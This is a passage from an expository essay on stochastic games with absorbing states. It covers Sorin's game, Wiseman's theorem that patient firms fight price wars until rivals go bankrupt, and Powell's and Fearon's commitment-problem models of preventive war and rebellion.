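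Their theorem also needs a different definition of the minmax value. In another of their games, play soon moves to an absorbing state in which the players still have choices. Column could then hold Row to 0, but only by accepting −2 in every round. Any payoff in that state that gives Column at least its own minmax value of 0 gives Row at least 4. Row knows this, so it can count on 2.5 from the initial state, although the usual minmax calculation gives 0.5. A threat to punish after an irreversible change is therefore effective only to the extent that the punisher would be willing to carry it out once the change has happened.

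### A game in which patience never helps

In the prisoner's dilemma with Row's extra move, 3 each is out of reach for a simple reason: a patient Row can assure itself almost 4. This suggests a way to rescue the folk theorem. Perhaps patient players can sustain everything above their minmax values, as long as those values take the absorbing moves into account. Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, gives a game in which this is false:

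| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (1, 0)* | (0, 2)* |
| **Bottom** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Row decides when the game ends, and Column's choice in that round determines how it ends. Until then, the players receive the payoffs in the bottom row and play again.

Row's payoffs are those of the Big Match, so Row's minmax value is 1/2. Row can secure this by choosing Top with probability (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) every round, because it then averages 1/2 against both Left and Right.

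Column's minmax value is 2/3. If Column chooses Left with probability 2/3 each round, Top gives Column 2 forever with probability 1/3, and Bottom gives Column 1 with probability 2/3, so the expected payoff is 2/3 either way. Row can hold Column to 2/3 by choosing Top with probability (1 − δ)/(3 − δ) each round.

Both players would do better than (1/2, 2/3) if Row chose Top in the first round and Column chose Left with probability 0.6, which gives them expected payoffs of 0.6 and 0.8. But this is not an equilibrium. If Column knows that Row will choose Top, it chooses Right and gets 2 for ever, and Row can no longer punish it. If Row expects Right, it chooses Bottom. Sorin proved that (1/2, 2/3) is the only equilibrium payoff for every discount factor below 1.

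Let s be the probability that Row chooses Top in the first round of an equilibrium, and t the probability that Column chooses Left. Row can't choose Top for certain, because Column would then choose Right and leave Row with 0 instead of the 1/2 it could have secured. Column can't choose Left for certain either, because Row would then choose Top for certain.

Let w be the highest payoff that Column gets in any equilibrium, and take an equilibrium in which it gets w. Column chooses Right at least some of the time. If Row were certain to choose Bottom, Right would give Column 0 in this round and at most w on average from the next round on. That is worth at most δw, which is less than w, so Row must sometimes choose Top. Column must then sometimes choose Left, since Row would never choose Top if Column were certain to choose Right.

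Because Column uses both of its actions, each must be worth w. After Bottom, the players face the same game again, and Column can expect at most w from it. This gives one inequality for Left and one for Right:

w ≤ (1 − s)(1 − δ + δw)

w ≤ 2s + (1 − s)δw.

Adding twice the first line to the second and collecting terms gives

3w[1 − δ(1 − s)] ≤ 2[1 − δ(1 − s)],

so w is at most 2/3. Column can secure 2/3, so it gets exactly that in every equilibrium.

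By the same reasoning as before, both players randomise in every equilibrium. Let u be Row's highest equilibrium payoff. Top gives Row 1 for ever with probability t, so u = t. Bottom is worth at most (1 − t)(1 − δ) + δu. Substituting u for t gives u ≤ (1 − u)(1 − δ) + δu, which simplifies to u ≤ 1 − u. Row therefore gets at most 1/2, and it can guarantee itself that much.

The players can reach this payoff with *stationary* strategies, which prescribe the same probabilities in every round. Row chooses Top with probability (1 − δ)/(3 − δ), and Column tosses a fair coin. Row's probability is 1 in 21 at δ = 0.9 and 1 in 201 at δ = 0.99, so Row tends to end the game later when the players are more patient. The rounds before Row ends the game carry two thirds of the total weight at every discount factor. The players' payoffs sum to 1 in those rounds and to 3/2 on average afterwards, so their combined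 payoff is always 7/6.

Sorin notes that, oddly, Column's coin toss in these strategies does not guarantee Column 2/3, since Column would get only 1/2 if Row never chose Top. Column could guarantee 2/3 by choosing Left two times in three, but then Row would have a reason to choose Top at once.

In a prisoner's dilemma with a permanent grab, the players cooperate by holding back from the absorbing move. In Sorin's game, the efficient course is to end the game at once, but the players fail to do so because they can't agree on how it should end. If they agreed that Row would choose Bottom for ever, they would share only 1 per round, which is less than the 7/6 that their minmax values add up to, so at least one of them would do better by breaking the agreement. Powell's condition for the inefficient use of power also compares what the players can secure for themselves with what there is to share.

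### Play without discounting

Sorin proved a second theorem, with nearly the opposite conclusion, for infinite play without discounting. Equilibrium here requires that, for every positive ε, the players have a pair of strategies that meets two conditions in every sufficiently long game. The players' average payoffs must be within ε of the target, and neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

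The equilibrium payoffs are then exactly the efficient ones that give each player at least its minmax value. They form the line segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), which includes (0.6, 0.8) but not the discounted equilibrium payoff, (1/2, 2/3).

Inefficient payoffs cannot arise in equilibrium because the players receive a total of only 1 per round while the game continues. Suppose there were a real chance that Row would never choose Top. After enough rounds without Top, the players could be almost sure that Row would never choose it. Their combined payoff from then on would fall short of the sum of their minmax values by about 1/6, and at least one of them could gain about 1/12 by deviating. So in equilibrium the game must end with near certainty, and without discounting, the rounds before it ends do not affect the players' overall payoffs.

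To reach (0.6, 0.8), Column chooses Left with probability 0.6 in every round. Top is then worth 0.6 to Row and Bottom is worth 0.4 per round, so Row wants to choose Top at some point. Row does not discount, so it can delay this without loss and see whether Column keeps to the agreed frequency.

Row's waiting strategy comes from David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson's 1968 solution of the undiscounted Big Match. No fixed probability of choosing Top works in that game. If Row has any fixed chance of choosing Top, Column can choose Right until it happens and leave Row with 0. If Row never chooses Top, Column can choose Left for ever, again leaving Row with 0. Blackwell and Ferguson instead made the probability depend on Column's past choices. In the version that Renault presents, Row chooses Top with probability

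1/(m + M + 1)²,

where M is a large fixed number and m is how many more times Column has chosen Right than Left. For any ε, a large enough M secures Row at least 1/2 − ε in all sufficiently long games.

Sorin moves the balance point of this strategy from 50% Left to 60% Left. If Column chooses Left too often to collect 1 each round, Row becomes more likely to choose Top, and Top with Left gives Column 0 for ever. If Column chooses Right too often, hoping to get 2 for ever, Row becomes less likely to choose Top, and Column gets 0 in the meantime. Column gains at most a negligible amount from either deviation.

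With discounting, if Column chooses Left 60% of the time, each round that Row waits to play Top lowers Row's payoff by 0.2(1 − δ). This loss is tiny when δ is near 1, but it is large enough that Row does best by choosing Top in the first round, and Column then switches to Right. The loss remains however close δ comes to 1, so the discounted equilibria do not approach the undiscounted ones.

The contrast depends on players who calculate exactly and pursue any gain, however small. According to Renault and Ziliotto, an undiscounted equilibrium of this kind is also an approximate equilibrium of the discounted game. For any ε > 0, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from the same strategies when δ is close enough to 1. Two very patient players who ignore small enough gains could therefore get close to (0.6, 0.8), which Sorin's first theorem rules out for players who pursue every gain.

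### Other games with absorbing states

Sorin's game is only one example, and other games with absorbing states behave differently. As Sorin notes, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that in games of pure conflict the undiscounted value always equals the limit of the discounted values, so those games have no such gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, patience still supports cooperation if the permanent grab leaves the deviator worse off.

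Cooperation can appear and disappear as players become more patient. In one of Renault and Ziliotto's games, Row can take 1/2 per round for ever, leaving Column with 0, or let the game go on. If Row lets it go on, Column can take 1/2 per round for ever, leaving Row with 0, or also let it go on. If both let the game go on, Row gets 1 per round and Column gets 0 until they both switch in the same round, after which Column gets 1 per round for ever. If only one of them switches, both get −1 per round for ever.

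Neither player will accept less than the 1/2 it could have taken, and the two never have more than 1 to share, so they must switch at a moment that gives each exactly half. If Row has its turn for N rounds, this requires δᴺ = 1/2, which holds at δ = 0.5, about 0.71, about 0.79 and so on. At these discount factors, some equilibrium gives both players 1/2, but at all others Column gets 0 in every equilibrium. These discount factors get closer together near 1, but there are always gaps between them, so the set of equilibrium payoffs has no limit as δ approaches 1. A small change in this game's payoffs would undo this result, but Renault and Ziliotto also construct a game in which there is still no limit after small changes.

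Something like the ordinary folk theorem may still hold in a game with an absorbing state. Pęski and Wiseman correct an example of Dutta's in which the players can move permanently from one state to another. They show that sufficiently patient players can sustain every achievable payoff that gives both of them more than 0. The players stay in the first state for an agreed number of rounds and then make the permanent move together. If Row deviates early, they move at once and play an equilibrium that is worse for Row. If Column deviates, they restart the count. This works because the absorbing state in Dutta's example is itself a repeated game, in which Row can get anything from 0 to 3. In Sorin's game the final payoffs are fixed, so the players can no longer reward or punish each other.

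## Driving rivals out for good

The final payoffs in Sorin's game are fixed in advance, but competition between firms can create an absorbing state by itself. A firm that runs out of money closes, and its rivals no longer have to share the market with it or fear its retaliation. Wiseman proves an "anti-folk theorem" for such markets, showing that under certain conditions, sufficiently patient firms cannot collude. In every Nash equilibrium, a price war breaks out almost immediately and lasts until at most one firm is left.

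### Firms that can bankrupt one another

In Wiseman's model, each firm has a level of financial strength that all the firms can observe. In the simplest version, the levels run from K, the strongest, down to 1, and a firm that drops to 0 is bankrupt and earns nothing from then on. In each period, the firms choose their prices or quantities and collect their profits. Each firm's strength then moves up or down at random, with odds that depend on its profit and current strength. Strength does not directly affect sales or costs. It works like a cash reserve for a firm that cannot borrow freely, and matters only because a weak firm is closer to bankruptcy.

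Any firm can start a price war, making the market so unprofitable that its rivals eventually go bankrupt. The attacker suffers too and may go bankrupt first, but it is more likely to outlast its rivals when it is strong and they are weak.

The main theorem rests on three assumptions. Firms can avoid bankruptcy by colluding, because a firm that earns an equal share of the highest joint profit never goes bankrupt. A firm can also drive its rivals into bankruptcy without making its own bankruptcy certain. Finally, the strength of every surviving firm keeps changing, so that it can move from any level to any other, or very near it, within a limited time on average.

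Wiseman explains why the theorem needs something close to each of these assumptions. If no firm could bankrupt another, the market would be an ordinary repeated game, and the usual punishments would sustain collusion. If the firms' strengths could stay permanently at some combination, patient firms could share the market from then on. If no firm could avoid bankruptcy, every firm would eventually fail whatever it did. The basic model also allows no new firms to enter.

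### Why patient firms fight

Two firms sell identical goods, and each is either strong or weak, as in the earlier examples. Together they can earn at most a monopolist's profit, which we can set at 1 per period. In each period of a price war, each firm has the same small chance of dropping one level.

When a strong firm fights a weak one, the first drop is equally likely to hit either firm. If it hits the weak firm, the strong firm wins. If it hits the strong firm, both are weak, and each has an even chance of winning. The strong firm therefore wins with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

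Because the war takes time, an impatient firm values it at less than 3/4. If the chance of a drop is 10% per period, the strong firm's average payoff from the war is 0.42 at δ = 0.9, 0.55 at δ = 0.95 and 0.70 at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the payoff approaches the probability of winning.

A firm that is weak today can wait until it is strong and its rival is weak, which will happen at some point as long as both firms survive. A very patient firm loses almost nothing by waiting, so each could expect nearly 3/4 per period by colluding until its moment comes and then attacking. Together they would expect nearly 1.5, but the whole market is worth only 1, so in equilibrium they cannot both be sure of surviving until their moment comes.

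The same comparison limits how long peace can last. Let P be the probability that both firms get their moment before either goes bankrupt. In equilibrium, each firm's payoff must be at least about 3/4 × P, and the two payoffs cannot add up to more than 1, so P is at most about 2/3. If both firms survive that long, the same argument applies again. The probability that they survive 12 such rounds is at most (2/3)¹², which is less than 1%. The expected length of a round has an upper bound that does not depend on δ, so as δ approaches 1, the 12 rounds together contribute almost nothing to the average payoff.

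A strong firm facing a weak one has a reason to attack at once, because its position can only get worse. If it waits until the rival has the advantage, the rival can secure 3/4 and leave it with at most 1/4. The weak firm would be willing to promise the strong firm 3/4 of all future profits to prevent the war. But once the weak firm became strong, it would do better to fight than to keep paying. The strong firm foresees this and attacks. Powell describes the same commitment problem, and Wiseman notes that firms able to bind themselves to future prices would not have to fight.

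In an ordinary market for identical goods, the harshest punishment is a price war that nobody can win, which gives every firm zero profit. A price war is also the harshest punishment in Wiseman's model, but a strong firm has a good chance of winning it. The war is therefore worth nearly 3/4 of the monopoly profit to that firm, so the firm has little reason to fear it.

### Condition NC and the first two theorems

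For the general case, Wiseman defines a firm's guaranteed chance of winning as the probability that it outlasts all its rivals in a war it starts, even if they do everything they can to stop it. Let α\*(n) be this chance at the best possible moment, when the firm is at the highest level and its n − 1 rivals are at the lowest. Let πM be the monopoly profit and πC(n) the most that n firms can earn together. *Condition NC* is

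α\*(n)πM > πC(n)/n.

The condition is that a firm at its best moment expects more from a price war than from an equal share of the highest joint profit. When the firms sell identical goods at the same constant cost, πC(n) equals πM, and the condition reduces to α\*(n) > 1/n. The two firms in the example meet it because 3/4 exceeds 1/2.

By Theorem 1, if Condition NC holds for every number of firms from two up to the number in the market, sufficiently patient firms fight until at most one is left. The war may last many periods, but it takes up a vanishing share of discounted time. Each firm's chance of being the survivor cannot be appreciably lower than its own guaranteed chance of winning, or appreciably higher than one minus the sum of the other firms' guaranteed chances. In the example, a firm that starts out strong against a weak rival therefore has a chance very close to 3/4, and the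 rival has a chance very close to 1/4. As in Sorin's game, the players could jointly achieve many other payoffs that give each more than its minmax value, but none of these is an equilibrium payoff.

Condition NC refers to an equal share, but the theorem also covers unequal shares because the proof only compares the total the firms can secure with the total available to divide. For firms that differ in costs or bankruptcy risk, Wiseman replaces the condition with one based on the sum of what they can secure. A firm with a permanent advantage also has a reason to attack, since it does best to fight when its advantage is greatest.

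Theorem 1 leaves open the possibility that evenly matched firms collude for some time while each waits to see whether its position improves. Theorem 2 rules this out for identical goods when the chance of bankruptcy in any one period is small and higher profits make a firm stronger. The market price then stays close to cost with high probability as long as two or more very patient firms remain. If the price were high, a firm could strengthen itself and weaken its rivals by slightly undercutting them. In the ordinary folk theorem the rivals would punish this later, but here the firms' strengths determine their future payoffs almost completely, which leaves hardly any room for punishment.

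### When attacking costs more than defending

In the example, a price war hurts both sides equally. Wiseman also studies a market in which the attacker suffers more. It is a form of *Cournot competition*, the standard model in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. There are two firms, the price falls as total output rises, and each firm's costs rise with the square of its output. To leave its rival with no profit, a firm has to produce so much that the price drops to zero, and it makes a heavy loss itself.

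Two numbers describe the difficulty. The attacker's strength drops θ times as often as its rival's, and the two firms can earn R times as much by colluding as one of them could earn alone. R lies between 1 and 2, because two firms that each produce a little have lower costs than one firm that produces a lot. Condition NC now requires the attacker to win with a probability above R/2. Wiseman shows that it holds if the number of strength levels, K, exceeds

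θ/[(1 − R/2)e] + 1,

where e is about 2.718. With more levels, an attacker can start the war with a larger reserve. If there are only two levels, a θ below 4 − 2R is enough.

Suppose collusion earns 50% more than monopoly, so R is 1.5 and the attacker must win more than three wars in four. The formula gives 2.5 for θ = 1, 3.9 for θ = 2 and 15.7 for θ = 10, so three, four and 16 levels are enough. Wiseman's 2016 manuscript gives 14.7 for θ = 10, which is the formula's value without the final 1. The proof in the published supplement includes the 1.

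The formula slightly overstates the number of levels needed, and 15 are enough when θ is 10. If drops are rare, an attacker at level K loses to a rival at level 1 only if the next K drops all hit the attacker. The probability of this is [θ/(1 + θ)]ᴷ, which must be below 1/4. It is about 0.263 for 14 levels and 0.239 for 15.

Even a firm that uses up its reserves ten times as fast as its victim may therefore attack, provided that it can sometimes build up a large enough lead. But in a market with 15 levels of strength, it may take a very long time for one firm to be at the top while the other is at the bottom. The theorem applies to firms patient enough to wait, but it does not specify how patient they must be.

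### Games that any player can end

Theorem 4 extends the argument beyond prices and bankruptcy to any game in which players can, in some states, stop play and collect a final payoff that depends on the state. Each player who can ever stop the game has a highest final payoff that it can get by doing so. If these payoffs add up to more than all the players together could get by continuing for ever, very patient players will end the game almost at once. As before, the state must keep moving while play continues, so that every player's best moment to stop eventually comes.

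For example, suppose two parties govern together and share benefits worth 10 a year. Either can force an election, and the result decides who governs from then on. An election held when one party is at its most popular gives that party an expected 6 a year and its partner 1. Two very patient parties will not govern together for long, because 10 a year is not enough to give each of them the 6 it could expect from an election at its most popular. They separate even though an election leaves them with only 7 a year between them. Wiseman's suggested examples include deciding when to call an election, and an employer who tries to break a strike by making short-lived offers to one worker after another.

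In the earlier example, each player was a danger to the other at the same time. Theorem 4 also applies when the players take turns having the advantage, even if one of them is helpless today. Patient players value a future opportunity almost as much as a present one, so the sum includes both.

A player who can never end the game adds nothing to the sum of final payoffs, but its payoff still counts towards the total that continued play can yield. If only one player can stop the game, the theorem applies only when that player could get more by stopping than all the players together could get by continuing. Otherwise, the others may be able to offer that player enough to make continuing worthwhile.

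### Why many oligopolies last

Industries with a few large firms often go on for decades without the firms trying to drive each other out, which is an obvious objection to the theorem. Wiseman accepts that such stable industries are far more common than the kind his theorem describes. He expects it to matter mainly where firms face a real prospect of forced exit fairly soon, such as in a new industry that requires large investments or one with falling demand. Each of his explanations for stability removes one of the theorem's conditions.

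A firm counts as patient here only if financial strengths change quickly compared with the rate at which it discounts the future. If they change only once in a generation, even an owner who plans far ahead may be too impatient for the theorem to apply.

The number of firms also matters. With a fixed discount factor, adding a firm can make collusion easier or harder, because a firm with more rivals gets a smaller share of the collusive profit but is also less likely to win a war. In Wiseman's earlier example, three firms can only just collude at δ = 0.9, while two or four cannot. By undercutting at the best moment, a firm can get 50.6% of the monopoly profit against one rival and 25.2% against three, both slightly more than an equal share. A price war among four firms might therefore stop once one has gone bankrupt, since the remaining three can collude.

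**Unequal shares.** Firms that are not too patient can prevent a war by giving more of the profit to whichever is stronger. In another of Wiseman's examples, with two firms and δ = 0.95, a strong firm facing a weak one can get 57.7% by undercutting, so an equal split fails. If the stronger firm instead takes 90% of the profit while its advantage lasts, it can expect 63.8% in the long run and has no reason to fight. The weaker firm gets only 10% for now but expects 36.2% in the long run, because it may become the stronger one later. That is more than the 26.8% it would get by undercutting.

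This arrangement would break down if the firms were more patient. The strong firm in the example would win about 68% of price wars, so the amounts that two very patient firms could each secure would add up to more than the market is worth, and no division of the profit could give both firms that much.

If the firms' products differ enough, a firm may gain nothing from driving out its rival, even if it is certain to succeed. In Wiseman's example, two firms are at opposite ends of a street, and customers prefer the nearer one. Each firm maximises its profit by serving only its own half of the street, whether or not the other firm exists, so together they earn exactly twice what one would earn alone.

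**Rules that prevent exit.** The Joint Executive Committee was an American railway cartel of the 1880s. When a member went bankrupt, the courts relieved it of most of its fixed costs and told it to cut prices to attract business. Because a price war could not drive out a competitor and might lower its costs, the usual threat of retaliation could still support collusion.

**Potential entry.** New competitors normally make it harder to keep prices high. In a 2006 study of European cartels that Wiseman cites, Harrington concludes that entry most likely destroyed the vitamin C cartel of the 1990s. Theorem 3 shows that the possibility of entry can instead make it easier to keep prices high. From time to time, a new firm gets one chance to enter the market for identical goods at a small cost. If there are already enough firms in the market and they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in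 which they all charge the monopoly price forever and no one enters.

The firms keep newcomers out by threatening a joint price war. A newcomer might hope to outlast a single monopolist, but it has little chance of outlasting many established firms, so it is not worth paying to enter. The possibility of entry also stops the established firms from attacking one another. If one of them breaks the agreement and survives the resulting war, new firms enter, continue the war and eventually bankrupt it. The winner's monopoly does not last, so W falls from the monopoly profit to close to zero.

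This is one of several possible equilibria, some of which have lower prices. Wiseman also assumes that firms have no fixed costs. If firms do have fixed costs, the market may be unable to support as many of them as the joint threat requires.

*A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2025) also studies a market that new rivals can enter after an earlier one has left. When one enters, the incumbent decides whether to tolerate it or price aggressively against it, and the newcomer decides whether to stay. Depending on the conditions, the incumbent may share the market, keep a monopoly, or fight one newcomer after another. In the last case, a firm that leaves does not return, but the incumbent's advantage lasts only until another firm enters.

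### Other models of bankruptcy

Toshikazu Kawakami and Yoshida found before Wiseman that patience can prevent collusion between firms that can ruin each other. In their 1997 model, as Wiseman describes it, a price war has a fixed length and whichever firm undercuts first is certain to win. If the firms are patient compared with the length of the war, each wants to undercut first. Wiseman's theorem shows that patience can prevent collusion even when victory is uncertain, as long as a firm expects its chance of winning to be high enough at its best moment.

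The result is less destructive in a later model, Kawakami's *Collusion and Predation Under the Condition of Stochastic Bankruptcy* (2010), which assumes that firms do not know one another's financial limits. If the firms are patient enough, there are always equilibria in which they keep prices low for some periods and then switch to collusive prices. Quartz reports a similar sequence in a model by economists at MIT, the University of Hong Kong and the University of Pennsylvania, in which firms may fight predatory price wars before settling into tacit collusion. Wiseman expects his own result to hold even if firms cannot see one another's strength, because strengths keep changing and a firm at its strongest always has reason to think that its rivals may have weakened.

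In *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints*, Carmen Beviá, Luis Corchón and Yosuke Yasuda leave out the random changes in strength. The two firms in their model cannot save profits, and a firm that makes a loss in any period closes at once. One firm has lower costs and can sometimes produce enough to push the price below its rival's cost while keeping it above its own.

Suppose that the price equals 13 minus total output, and that a unit costs one firm 1 and the other 4. In the ordinary one-period equilibrium, the cheaper firm produces 5 units and earns 25, while its rival produces 2 and earns 4. If the cheaper firm raises its output to slightly more than 7, the price drops just below 4. It then earns about 21 in that period and 36 as a monopolist in every later one. It refrains only if

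25 ≥ 21(1 − δ) + 36δ,

which requires δ to be no more than about 0.27. This is the costly grab again, with T below R and W above it, so only an impatient firm leaves its rival alone.

The threat of returning to the one-period equilibrium therefore cannot support collusion between patient firms in this case. Other threats may work if average costs rise with output, because a firm then makes itself less efficient by flooding the market. The analysis centres on *bankruptcy-free* outputs, at which neither firm makes a loss and neither can bankrupt the other without bankrupting itself. Sufficiently patient firms can sustain any profits that come from such outputs and exceed a modified minmax value. The minmax value has to be modified because a firm that punishes its rival too severely may bankrupt itself.

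Some collusion survives in this model because the firms can choose outputs that keep both safe. In Wiseman's model, safety also depends on luck, and no agreement about prices or quantities can prevent one firm from eventually becoming much stronger than the other.

The number of firms also matters. According to Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, in *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, two very patient firms must, under a further technical condition, keep to bankruptcy-free outputs in every period, but three firms need not. If all the firms expect the last two to compete fiercely, none gains by eliminating the third. The expected competition lowers the payoff after the absorbing move, just as new entrants do in Wiseman's Theorem 3.

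In two other models, firms can collude only if the discount factor is neither too low nor too high, as in the earlier example of a quick gain followed by a damaging fight. Coloma finds both a lower and an upper limit on the discount factor, and Dargaud, Sekeris and Menuet (2023), in *Collusion and Predation Under Cournot Competition*, find that two firms may sustain collusion at intermediate discount factors.

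### Vanderbilt and other price wars

The steamboat war between Vanderbilt's Union Line and the poorer Exchange Line fits the model well. Wiseman quotes a biographer of Vanderbilt who describes the Union Line's losses as planned and as "an investment in future prices".

Other evidence about Vanderbilt is harder to reconcile with this motive. American Heritage's *To the Swiftest* (2025) quotes a New York Times article, written at his death in 1877, saying that he never set up a monopoly after defeating his rivals and always kept his fares low. If that were true, he would have had no monopoly profits to fight for. But *To the Swiftest* also reports that he was always willing to leave a route if his competitors paid him enough. In the 1850s George Law and his allies paid him $56,000 a month to take his ships off the Panama run.

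Such payments resemble Wiseman's unequal shares more than a war fought until one firm is driven out. Vanderbilt could come back if the money stopped, so a monthly payment gave both sides a reason to keep the agreement. Steamboat owners also formed cartels, and in one year the Hudson River Association paid a dividend equal to 70% of the capital its owners had invested. The steamboat industry, and even Vanderbilt's own career, therefore includes examples of predation, payments to stay away and collusion.

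A single price war can show that firms will accept large losses to remove a competitor, but not that patient firms had no alternative, because nobody can observe the owners' discount factors or their chances of winning. Bankruptcies are also easier to find in the records than rivals who left each other alone. A price war may also have other causes, such as lower costs or a mistaken belief that the other side will soon give up.

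Cases in which a firm refused an offer of peace are more informative. Around 1900, Southern Bell Telephone was persistently losing money fighting local competitors. A competitor in Lynchburg, Virginia, proposed that both companies raise their rates and stop taking each other's subscribers, but Southern Bell refused. In Richmond, after five years of heavy losses, it bought its competitor for a third of the original asking price. Wiseman counts such a cheap sale as a forced exit, provided that something prevents financially strong firms from merging.

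The best evidence comes from studies that compare how firms treat weak and strong rivals. Fiona Scott Morton found that British shipping cartels around 1900 jointly cut prices when a new firm entered, especially if it had little money. Lerner compared prices in the disk drive industry from 1980 to 1988, before and after financing became hard to obtain. In the later years, firms charged less for drives that competed closely with those of poorly funded rivals. Both results support the idea that firms are more likely to attack financially weak rivals, but neither study tests whether greater patience makes an attack more likely.

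## Seizing an advantage before power shifts

In Wiseman's model, a strong firm attacks a weak one that is willing to pay for peace, because the payments would stop once the weak firm grew stronger. Political scientists have found the same problem in wars, coups and rebellions, where the two sides may fight even though they can pay each other openly.

### Why the weaker side cannot simply pay

Fighting is wasteful, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the basic argument with two states that dispute something worth 1. Suppose each state has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Each can then expect 0.4 from war, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives state A between 0.4 and 0.6. This interval is the *bargaining range*. If both states know all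 these numbers, A can demand almost 0.6, and B will agree.

One explanation for war is that states do not know each other's strength and have reasons to bluff about their own. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell doubts that this explains long wars. A quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and a tenth last more than 25 years, which gives both sides plenty of time to learn how strong the other is. Powell therefore looks for reasons two sides might be unable to agree even when neither has secrets.

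Suppose the two sides share benefits of 1 in every period. The stronger side could fight now and lock in an average payoff of L. If it could do the same in every later period, the weaker side could keep the peace by giving it L each time. The weaker side would have a reason to keep doing so because the threat would remain, and neither side would have to trust the other beyond the current period.

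Now suppose the stronger side's lock-in value will fall to L′ in the next period. From then on the weaker side will have to give it only L′. The stronger side will therefore accept a payment x today only if

(1 − δ)x + δL′ ≥ L.

With L = 0.6, L′ = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, x must be at least 2.4, so the weaker side would have to hand over at least 2.4 times the total available to share this period. It would be willing to spread the payment over several periods, but the other side will soon be unable to enforce the later instalments.

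Powell points out that this problem is worse in hard times, when there is less to hand over, and that a loan or foreign aid can ease it. With enough borrowed money, the weaker side could pay the full price before power shifts.

Concessions made to avoid a war can also shift power. Powell (2006) discusses disputes over sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. A state that gives up strategically valuable land becomes weaker and may face a larger demand next time.

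### Powell's inefficiency condition

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell turns this reasoning into a general condition for stochastic games with two players, i and j. Let Mᵢ and Mⱼ be the average payoffs that the players can lock in from the current state. Let Mᵢ′ be the average payoff that player i can expect to lock in from the next period on, and let B be the highest total that the two players could get together. Powell measures the lock-in values by each player's minmax value in the rest of the game, and sets the scale so that no payoff is negative. The condition is

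Mⱼ + δMᵢ′ > B.

Suppose the players try to follow an efficient plan, meaning one that wastes nothing. Player i can secure Mᵢ′ from the next period on, so the plan must give i at least δMᵢ′. This leaves at most B − δMᵢ′ for player j. If j can lock in more than that now, j will abandon the plan. If every efficient plan has some chance of leading to a state where this happens, every Nash equilibrium is inefficient.

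The same condition can also be written as

δMᵢ′ − Mᵢ > B − (Mᵢ + Mⱼ).

The left side is the expected growth in player i's power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the players can share beyond what each could secure alone. Bargaining therefore fails when power shifts by more than the surplus in a single period.

In an ordinary repeated game this cannot happen, because the game is the same in every period and so Mᵢ′ equals Mᵢ. Any equilibrium gives each player at least its minmax value, so B is at least Mᵢ + Mⱼ. Since δ is below 1, Mⱼ + δMᵢ cannot be larger than B. In Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player can secure 1, and 1 + δ is far below the 6 they can share.

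Cooperation can still fail when the condition does not hold. Impatient players defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for the immediate gain. In Sorin's game, the players can guarantee themselves only 1/2 and 2/3 out of a possible total of 2, yet every discounted equilibrium is inefficient.

Powell's condition compares the current period with the next one, so it can hold at moderate discount factors. Wiseman's Theorem 4 adds up what players could get at their best moments, which may be far apart, so it applies only when players are very patient.

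### Preventive war

Powell applies the condition to a declining state and a rising state that dispute territory worth 1 per period. The rising state would win a war today with probability p and a war next period with probability p + Δ. The winner keeps all the territory forever. Whoever wins, the war lowers the declining state's payoff by d and the rising state's by r in every period from then on.

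By fighting now, the declining state locks in an average payoff of 1 − p − d. By fighting next period, the rising state could lock in p + Δ − r. The total to be shared is 1, so war is certain if

(1 − p − d) + δ(p + Δ − r) > 1,

which simplifies to

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr.

The table shows what this means when p = 0.3 and both costs are 0.1.

| Δ, the rise in the rising state's chance of winning | The condition makes war certain |
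|---|---|
| 0.15 | at no discount factor |
| 0.2 | at no discount factor |
| 0.25 | if δ is above 0.89 |
| 0.3 | if δ is above 0.8 |
| 0.5 | if δ is above 0.57 |

With Δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the declining state can get 0.6 by fighting. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory today, which adds 0.1 to its average payoff. From the next period on, the rising state can secure 0.5, which leaves the declining state at most 0.5 and adds at most 0.45. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.55, less than fighting, so the declining state attacks. At δ = 0.7, waiting is worth up to 0.65, and the condition no longer rules out peace. A more patient state gives less weight to a concession today and more to the later periods in which it will be weak.

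In Powell's full model, war can start at slightly lower discount factors than these. The rising state already holds some of the territory, so the declining state cannot expect to have all of it today. This difference disappears as δ approaches 1.

The speed of the shift matters more than its final size. If the rising state's chance of winning grows by 0.1 in each of three periods, it ends up as strong as after a single jump of 0.3, but the condition never holds because no single step is large enough to justify a war. The declining state can instead concede a little at a time. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, call the rising state's side of this "salami tactics".

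The safety of small shifts also depends on the assumption that war does permanent damage. In Fearon's earlier version, which Tingley used for an experiment, a war costs each side a fixed amount once, and the rising side makes all the offers. If c is the cost to the declining side, and the rising side's chance of winning grows from p₁ to p₂, the declining side fights when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches 0 and the left side approaches p₂ − p₁. A declining side that is patient enough will therefore fight over any permanent shift, however small. With c = 0.1, a rise from p₁ = 0.3 to p₂ = 0.45 leads to war once δ is above about 0.69, although a shift of that size never leads to war in the table.

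### Rebellions, coups and policy insulation

Power can also swing back and forth. Powell shows that his condition matches the one in Fearon's model of secessionist war, in which a government is usually strong but occasionally weak, and rebels can fight only when it is weak.

Suppose, in a simplified version with made-up numbers, that the government is weak in one period out of ten, at random, and that δ is 0.9. A war destroys one period's benefits and then gives each side an even chance of controlling the region for good, so the rebels can secure 0.45 by fighting when the government is weak. From the next period on, the government can secure about 0.71, even if the rebels attack at every opportunity, because it will probably be strong for some time. The rebels fight because 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.71 is about 1.09, which is more than 1.

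If the government were always weak, it could secure only 0.45 from the next period on. The sum would then be about 0.86, so the two sides could agree. A permanently weak government can make credible promises, because the rebels can punish it whenever it breaks them. In this example, war is certain only if the government is weak in fewer than about 19% of periods.

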